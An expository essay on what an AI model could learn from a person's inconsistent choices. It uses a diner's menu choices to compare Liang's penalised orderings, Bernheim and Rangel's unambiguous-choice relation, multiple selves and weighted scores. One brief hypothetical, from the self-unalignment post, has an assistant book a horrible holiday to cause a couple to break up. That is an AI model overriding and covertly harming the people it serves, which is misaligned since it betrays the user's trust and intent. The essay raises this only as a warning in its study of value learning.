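The lower limit works because at most about en choices are errors, so an ordering that explains only errors gains less than its penalty. The upper limit works because about d(1 − e)ᴷn clashes survive the errors, and each ordering we omit adds at least one unexplained choice to every surviving clash. A suitable penalty exists only if errors are rare. Each clash uses K choices, so d can't exceed 1/K. By Liang's estimate, this limits the error rate to roughly 10% for five orderings and 5% for ten.

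In practice we don't know the error rate, and the answer can depend on it. Crawford and Pendakur found that five orderings explained all the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. One ordering leaves 179 purchases unexplained and two leave 79. If we expect errors in about 5% of purchases and set the penalty for each ordering at 25 purchases, Liang's method returns three orderings. It returns all five only if the penalty is below 8 purchases, which would make sense only if fewer than 1.6% were errors. Liang therefore considers the purchases that require the last two orderings better explained as errors.

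Leaving out the penalty can also make predictions worse. In one of Liang's simulations, a person with a single ordering made noisy choices in five contexts. After 20 choices, a method that fitted a separate ordering to each context correctly predicted 64% of new choices. The penalised method predicted 77 to 84%, depending on the size of the penalty.

The penalty separates common patterns from rare ones, which helps distinguish values from errors only if errors are rare and values aren't. Someone who regularly orders too much food when hungry, and regrets it every time, makes a systematic mistake. Given enough observations of these meals, Liang's method would assign that person a preference ordering that favours large meals. Treating whatever is common as a value is another normative assumption.

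### From the number of selves to their preferences

We can know how many orderings a person follows and still be unable to identify them. Suppose a person sometimes follows the ordering abc and sometimes bac. We could replace bac with bca and still explain every choice, because abc already accounts for choosing a over c. But an assistant using bca would wrongly infer that the person sometimes prefers c to a. Liang proves that no set of three or more orderings can be recovered from choices alone, even without errors. A pair can be recovered only if the best option in each ordering is the worst in the other.

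The method tends to choose orderings that disagree, because they explain more choices for the same penalty. Liang therefore proposes another penalty, on the number of different choices that the orderings allow. With menus of two or three options, abc and bac allow six choices, while abc and bca allow seven, so the penalty favours abc and bac, the correct pair. If every deliberate choice appears often enough compared with the errors, this version recovers exactly which choices are deliberate, although several sets of orderings may still be consistent with them.

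To recover the orderings themselves, we need information beyond the choices. Liang suggests recording the context of each choice, such as whether someone is buying insurance or saving for retirement. If each context always goes with the same ordering, there can be no more orderings than contexts, and we can use the choices to infer which contexts share an ordering. Liang cites a study by Einav and colleagues in which a single attitude to risk could explain the decisions of just over 30% of people across six financial domains. For a household, we could record who did the shopping. We could also offer people the same menu several times in the same context to estimate how often they make errors, and use that error rate to set the penalty for each ordering.

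If we record the contexts, Liang's method finds the correct ordering for each one as the data grow, provided that each deliberate choice is common enough in its context to stand out from the errors. If we treated every dinner as a separate context, we would have only one choice in each and could not tell whether it was a mistake.

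## What should an AI pursue when no single reward explains a person's choices?

Suppose a friend chooses x when you offer x and y, but y when you offer x, y and z. Should you buy x or y as a present? Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, start from this puzzle. You could buy y, because your friend chose it from the longer list, or x, because your friend chose it when only x and y were offered. They argue that any ranking of the two is a value judgment that comes from outside the choices.

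The diner's choices have the same form, with chicken as x, steak as y and frog's legs, which he never orders, as z. Suppose he is running late for dinner and asks an AI assistant to order for him. No ranking of the dishes fits his past choices, so the assistant needs some other way to pick one, or a reason to leave the choice to him.

### He has a utility function and chooses badly

Ambitious value learning assumes that there is a utility function worth finding behind a person's imperfect choices. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a children's game that makes this assumption easy to believe. A child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. A learner that assumed their choices matched their preferences would conclude that they prefer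 fewer treats. It is much more likely that they want more treats and can't stop themselves from pointing at the fuller tray.

We can give the diner a utility function too, if we include his beliefs. Suppose a well-cooked steak is worth 10 to him, a badly cooked one 0, chicken 6 and frog's legs 2. He then prefers steak to chicken only if he thinks the chance of a good steak is above 60%. If he puts it at 50% when he reads the short menu and 80% when he sees frog's legs, steak is worth 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, which explains all his choices. An assistant that knows from reviews that the kitchen cooks steak well 90% of the time should order steak from either menu, which is better for him on average than the chicken he orders from the short one.

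Knowing why someone wants a thing also helps with choices they have never faced. You can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, even if you have never seen him near one. De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives this example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, where he argues that people value most outcomes partly for their effects on other things they value. An AI could therefore infer some values from others without observing a choice for each. But he leaves open what the AI should do when a want depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless.

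But another account of the diner's mistakes fits his choices just as well. Perhaps frog's legs make steak look like a moderate choice, and he wishes afterwards that he had ordered chicken. In that case, the assistant should order chicken from either menu. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we can't tell from choices alone which account is right.

One commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests first learning how people want their lives to go, then inferring their utility function from the lives they would prefer. A reply points out that this is also a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want to live. The commenter agrees that he is almost certainly wrong about how he wants to live, too.

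Chambers and Hayashi describe a more practical idea from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, which is to have people bet on what they will choose. If the diner bets on chicken and then orders steak, we treat the steak as a mistake. This gives no answer if his bets are inconsistent too.

Correcting someone's mistakes may not produce a consistent ranking of their options. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015) criticise economists who treat every departure from rational choice theory as an error. The assistant would have no error to correct if the diner knew everything about the kitchen, thought it over calmly, and still wanted steak only when frog's legs were on the menu.

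### There is no such function

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for an AI. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may be unable to put all those values on one scale. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. But a general assistant will encounter preferences that change over time and conflict between contexts, so "satisfy this person's preferences" is not a definite instruction. They propose that such an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate the standards for each role an AI takes on.

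Sotala's example of an addict supports part of this. The addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. A utility function over taking and not taking the drug can record which he does, but it leaves out his wish not to want the drug.

*The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post based mostly on Jan Kulveit's ideas, models a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What this person wants" could then mean the output of the mechanism, the wants of the parts, or the output of a better mechanism that always helps a part when it can do so without hurting another.

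An assistant can go wrong under either of the first two readings. Suppose you ask for help being more productive at work. An assistant that follows the request as the mechanism produced it might make you stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. Or suppose you ask for a holiday destination for you and your partner. An assistant that serves the parts might decide that, on reflection, you would rather break up, and book somewhere horrible to cause the breakup.

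A good assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense would presumably phone the diner. If he didn't answer, it could defer to him by ordering what he would have ordered from that menu, which is steak. This only requires the assistant to predict his choice, without deciding which dish is better for him.

But deferring can fail when his choice depends on the context. Suppose the restaurant's website lists only steak and chicken, and he would choose chicken from it. The menu at the table also has frog's legs, and from that one he would choose steak. "Do what he would have done" doesn't settle which menu counts. Somebody would have to specify that in the standards for a good assistant, and similar questions would arise for every other kind of conflict.

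The diner's choices are also weak evidence that he has no utility function. They rule out a fixed ranking of three dishes, but the function that includes his beliefs about the kitchen fits them perfectly. The case against utility functions therefore depends mostly on arguments about values that people can't compare, and very little on violations of IIA.

### Act only on what is unambiguous

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without asking what lies behind the choices. They say x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. The diner never takes frog's legs when he could have steak or chicken, so P* ranks both above frog's legs. He sometimes takes chicken when steak is available and sometimes takes steak when chicken is available, so P* doesn't rank those two.

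P* can't form a cycle if we know what the person takes from every finite menu. Suppose a P* b, b P* c and c P* a. The person has to take something from {a, b, c}, but one of the other options is unambiguously chosen over whatever they take, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for longer cycles.

P* also ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice. If P* doesn't rank x above y, the person sometimes takes y when x is available, so a relation that ranked x above y would imply that the person could have done better on that occasion.

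An assistant that followed P* would rule out frog's legs and ask the diner about the other dishes. If he ordered for himself, the assistant would not change his order, because P* never gives a reason to change what someone chose.

The number of pairs P* ranks depends on the kind of inconsistency. With three options, it ranks all three pairs if the choices follow an ordering. It ranks two if the pairwise choices form a cycle, or if they follow an ordering but the person takes the second-ranked option from the full menu, as the diner does. It ranks only one if they take the third-ranked option instead. With four options, it may rank none. Suppose someone's choices from pairs follow the ordering a, b, c, d, but they take c from {a, b, c}, b from {a, b, d} and d from the full menu. In every pair, each option is then chosen at least once when the other is available, so P* ranks neither above the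 other.

The customer who always buys the second-cheapest wine is a less artificial case. Given two wines, he buys the more expensive one, but he switches to the other if an even cheaper wine is added. With ten wines, P* ranks the cheapest below the other nine but leaves the other 36 of the 45 pairs unranked, so an assistant using P* to choose a bottle for him could rule out only the cheapest.

More evidence can't help, because each new choice can remove a ranking from P* but never add one. If the diner orders frog's legs from the full menu by accident even once, P* no longer ranks anything. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made when someone was confused or manipulated, but want the analyst to justify each exclusion. They acknowledge that choices alone can't settle some disputes about what to exclude. If a person prefers x a day in advance and y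 at the time, one analyst may trust the earlier, calmer choice and another the later one.

The problem grows when a decision affects many people. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, points out that if people's rankings have enough gaps, many or even all ways of dividing goods may count as Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. He argues that utilitarian methods can still give precise recommendations.

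P* also depends on what we count as the same option. We could describe one of the diner's options as "steak that he orders himself from a long menu", and then his choices would never conflict. But his record would give the assistant no guidance, because the assistant can't provide that option if it does the ordering. Bernheim and Rangel suggest including in an option's description the conditions that affect the experience, such as the colour of a car, and leaving out those that concern the act of choosing, such as when it takes place. If frog's legs on the menu indicate a better steak, steak from the long menu is a different option and the diner is consistent. If they only change how steak looks next to the other dishes, the conflict remains. So the assistant still needs to know something about why he chooses as he does.

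### Weigh the selves

Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, infer a person's selves, or motives, from the choices and use them to judge whether a change makes the person better off. Knowing these motives would be very useful to an assistant, because P* can't rank a dish that the diner has never seen on a menu. If the assistant knew that part of him wanted comfort and part wanted novelty, it could look for a new dish that offered both.

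However, more than one set of selves usually explains the same choices. Suppose the diner uses the earlier scoring rule, which gives 1, 0.7 and 0 points for first, second and last place on the full menu. Either of the two pairs of selves in the table then produces all his choices. His rule may overrate compromises, so the assistant gives second place only 0.5 points when it judges what would best satisfy his selves.

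| | First pair of selves | Second pair of selves |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier self, best dish first | 55%: chicken, steak, frog's legs | 60%: chicken, steak, frog's legs |
| Lighter self, best dish first | 45%: steak, frog's legs, chicken | 40%: frog's legs, steak, chicken |
| Diner's scores (chicken, steak, frog's legs) | 0.55, 0.84, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Assistant's scores (same order) | 0.55, 0.73, 0.23 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 |
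| Assistant orders | Steak | Chicken |

The diner's choices give the assistant no reason to believe in one pair of selves over the other, yet the two pairs lead it to order different dishes. It could avoid this by using the diner's own rule, under which it would order steak with either pair. But then it would only reproduce his choice from each menu, including the conflict between those choices, so the selves would add nothing.

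Green and Hojman consider all the sets of preferences that explain the choices and calculate bounds on how much better or worse off a change could leave the person. These bounds may be wide for the diner. The selves in the first pair agree that steak is better than frog's legs, but those in the second pair don't agree on the ranking of any two dishes. If the assistant ranked two dishes only when every self in every explanation agreed, it could not even rule out frog's legs.

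Bernheim and Rangel object that judging welfare by agreement between selves can also fail for a perfectly consistent person. Suppose someone always follows the ordering chicken, steak, frog's legs. Under the diner's rule, every choice can be explained by two selves, one with that ordering and 80% of the weight, and the other with the reverse ordering and 20%. These selves disagree about every pair of dishes, although the person has shown no sign of conflict.

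Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about planners and rewards, has proposed that an AI look beyond a person's choices to the partial preferences in their mental models. Each partial preference compares situations that differ in only a few respects. The AI would combine them into one utility function, using the person's preferences about their own preferences to help resolve conflicts. It could in principle use information about mental models to tell the two pairs of selves apart, for example if the diner never imagines frog's legs with any pleasure.

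*The self-unalignment problem* includes the objection that preferences about preferences can also conflict, and that there may be many stable ways to reconcile the two levels. The diner might want to be more adventurous and also want to stop worrying about what he eats. Which of these wins could depend on where the AI starts. The post also warns against giving each part of a person more computing power and letting the parts bargain, since some may gain more from it than others and upset the balance between them.

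### Add the value judgment openly

Chambers and Hayashi look for a method that turns any record of choice frequencies, however inconsistent, into a complete ranking. They don't claim to find the person's true preferences. Instead, they list conditions that the method should meet, of which these are the most important:

- **Combination:** If two records each rank x above y, so does any mixture of them.
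- **Diversity:** For any four options, some possible record would produce each strict ranking of them.
- **Binary independence and monotonicity:** The ranking of x and y depends only on how often the person chooses each of them, and choosing x more often counts in its favour.

Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the method must give each option x the score

U(x) = the sum of wₓ(S) P(x, S) over every menu S that contains x,

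where P(x, S) is the share of occasions on which the person takes x from S, and wₓ(S) is a positive weight that says how much this choice should count. If the names of the options make no difference, the weight depends only on the size of the menu. The theorem needs at least four options, but we can use the formula for three.

Let w₂ be the weight of each choice from a menu of two, and w₃ the weight of the choice from the menu of three. The diner takes chicken from two pairs, so chicken scores 2w₂. He takes steak from one pair and from the full menu, so steak scores w₂ + w₃. Frog's legs score 0. The assistant should therefore order steak if w₃ is larger than w₂ and chicken if w₃ is smaller. These two cases correspond to the two arguments about the present for a friend. If every choice counts equally, steak and chicken tie.

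The weights can matter even more with longer menus. The buyer of the second-cheapest wine picks the more expensive wine from any pair, so the most expensive wine ranks first if choices from pairs get nearly all the weight. If the choice from the full list gets nearly all the weight, the second-cheapest wine ranks first.

When someone's choices from all menus follow an ordering, however, any weights that depend only on menu size recover that ordering, so the value judgment matters only when the choices conflict. The scores are also less sensitive to occasional mistakes than P* is. If the diner orders frog's legs by accident on 1% of his visits, their score rises from 0 to 0.01w₃, and they stay last unless w₃ is far larger than w₂.

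The method's main weakness is that choosing an option always counts in that option's favour. Chambers and Hayashi acknowledge that an addict's choices would therefore imply that the drug makes the addict better off, even if the addict feels otherwise, and that their conditions rule out the opposite conclusion. The method also ignores the order of choices. Someone who takes x five times and then y five times may have learned to prefer y, but the method treats this the same as alternating between them because it uses only frequencies.

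### Ordering, asking and leaving alone

The table compares what the assistant would do under each view when the diner asks it to order from the full menu and when he orders chicken from the short menu himself. The last column lists what each view has to assume beyond his choices.

| View | He asks it to order | He orders chicken himself | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility function and mistakes | Acts: steak or chicken, depending on the model of his mistakes | May suggest steak | Which choices are mistakes |
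| No such function | Asks, or defers to what he would have ordered | Leaves it alone | What a good assistant does |
| Unambiguous choices only | Rules out frog's legs and asks | Leaves it alone | An AI should never overrule a choice |
| Several selves | Acts: steak or chicken, depending on the selves | May suggest steak | Which selves he has and how to count them |
| Open value judgment | Acts: steak or chicken, depending on the weights | May suggest steak | The conditions and the weights |

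The mathematical results don't justify the recommendations by themselves. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any relation that ranks more than P* must overrule some choice, but whether an AI may ever overrule a choice is a moral question. Most people would want it to do so in the case of the three-year-olds and their treats. Chambers and Hayashi prove that anyone who accepts their conditions must use a weighted score, but their proof gives no reason to accept the conditions.

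We need an assumption of this kind even when a single ordering fits perfectly. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a manager who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks the first. An observer may conclude that the manager prefers that candidate, when in fact the manager ignores the files' contents and always takes the one on top. An assistant that hired on the manager's behalf would need to know whether the choice reflected a preference between the candidates or only the order of their files.

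Asking the diner what he wants may not avoid these assumptions, because his answer can depend on how the assistant asks. Rubinstein and Salant point out that when choices violate IIA, splitting a decision into steps can change the result. If the assistant first asks whether he wants frog's legs, he says no. If it then asks whether he wants steak or chicken, he may well say chicken, as he does from the short menu. If it reads out all three dishes at once, he says steak. If the aim is to leave the decision to him, there is good reason to read out the full menu, since that at least gives him the choice he would have had at the table.
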